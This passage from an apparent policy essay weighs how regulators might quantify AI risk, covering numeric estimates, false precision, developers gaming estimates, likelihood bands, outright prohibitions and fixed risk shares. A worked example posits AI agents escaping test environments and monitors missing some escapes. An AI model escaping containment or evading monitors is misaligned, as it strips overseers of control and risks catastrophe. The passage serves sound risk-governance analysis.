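The whole argument is hard to quantify. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes that high confidence in the conclusion requires extremely high confidence in every claim that supports it. If a case rests on ten independent claims and the developer is 99% sure of each, the developer can be only about 90% sure that all ten are true. To be 99.9% sure, the developer would need 99.99% confidence in each claim. A regulator can still check some claims individually, such as whether the agent has no internet access, and can enforce those even if nobody can calculate the overall risk.

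### Whether to use numbers at all

People can see exactly where they disagree when they give their estimates as numbers. Two experts may both say that AI "significantly" helps ransomware gangs, while one means 20% more attacks and the other means ten times as many. Murray and colleagues give this as a reason for publishing estimates that they expect to revise. People can also check numerical estimates against what happens. If a risk model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and the damage stays the same, its makers have to find the mistake.

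Expert reviewers can sometimes catch false estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes a test in which researchers secretly altered three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a security expert for review, along with the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three. The test involved only one expert, in a field with plenty of past attacks, so it doesn't show that experts could spot a false estimate for loss of control.

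Stating risks as numbers also lets people compare them. A company that releases an AI model has accepted some chance of disaster, whether or not it writes that chance down. Warg and colleagues make the same argument about cars. Once the company publishes a number, people can ask why it accepts a higher risk than a chemical plant may impose on its neighbours.

The main objection is false precision. Someone who reads that ransomware will cost $103 million a year may never learn that the estimate ranges from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion. The problem gets worse as the figure moves from a technical report to a summary and then to a budget table, where it appears beside measured figures.

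Developers can also game the estimates without saying anything false. A company that wanted a low estimate of ransomware risk could ask a language model instead of human experts, pick a benchmark that its AI model does badly on, or assume that attackers already have good alternatives.

The last objection is that people can treat an estimate as permission to proceed. Once it is below the limit, those who want to release the model can cite it to anyone who is still worried, and the company has less reason to keep looking for what the estimate left out.

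These objections don't apply equally to the three kinds of incident. For failures, a developer can measure much of what it needs, so refusing to use numbers would waste good evidence. For misuse, numbers are useful for comparing safeguards and working out how strong they must be. For loss of control, it seems safer to use an estimate only as a reason to stop a release, never to justify one. If even an optimistic estimate is above the limit, the developer has a clear reason to stop, but an estimate below the limit shows very little, because a small change in the assumptions could raise it a thousandfold.

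### Wide bands, prohibitions and fixed shares

One compromise is to use bands instead of single figures. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes a proposal by Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) with ten risk levels and likelihood bands that span orders of magnitude. An expert who can't choose between 2% and 5% may still be confident that the answer lies between 1% and 10%.

Bands show the uncertainty, but they widen when analysts multiply them. If agents escape a test environment between 0.1 and 1 times a year, monitors miss between 1% and 10% of escapes, and between 0.1% and 1% of missed escapes end in catastrophe, the catastrophe rate is between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³ a year. This range spans a factor of 1,000 and includes the worked norm's share of 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. A cautious regulator would compare the top of the range with the limit, which would give the developer a reason to narrow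 the range with better evidence.

A regulator can also prohibit some things outright. Aviation rules require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure is. An equivalent rule for AI might forbid a developer from running a highly capable agent behind only one barrier, or without a tested way to shut it down. An inspector can check compliance with such a rule without estimating any probability. But nobody could tell in advance whether a developer was complying with a ban on the outcome itself, such as "no loss of control".

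It is hard to decide which models a prohibition should cover. Jackson and colleagues criticise developers' existing thresholds for treating a model as dangerous above a line and safe below it. A ban that applied only above a set test score would have the same fault, and it would fail if the developer underestimated the model, as OpenAI did before the break-in at Hugging Face. The ban would be safer if it applied to a model until the developer had shown that the model was below the line.

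The third compromise is to keep separate shares but forbid transfers between them. BMW's engineers can move allowances between scenarios because they estimate every scenario in roughly the same way. An AI developer might prove that harmful errors use only half of their share and ask to move the rest to loss of control. The developer would have measured the reduction in errors, but nobody could tell whether loss of control stayed within its larger share.

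Forbidding such transfers might force a developer with a surplus in one share to delay a useful product that slightly exceeds another, even if the total harm would be below the limit. That drawback seems acceptable for transfers between failures and loss of control, because the quality of the evidence differs so much. A ban is less justified within failures, because a developer that samples both medical and legal advice can measure the errors in each and show that a transfer leaves total harm unchanged.
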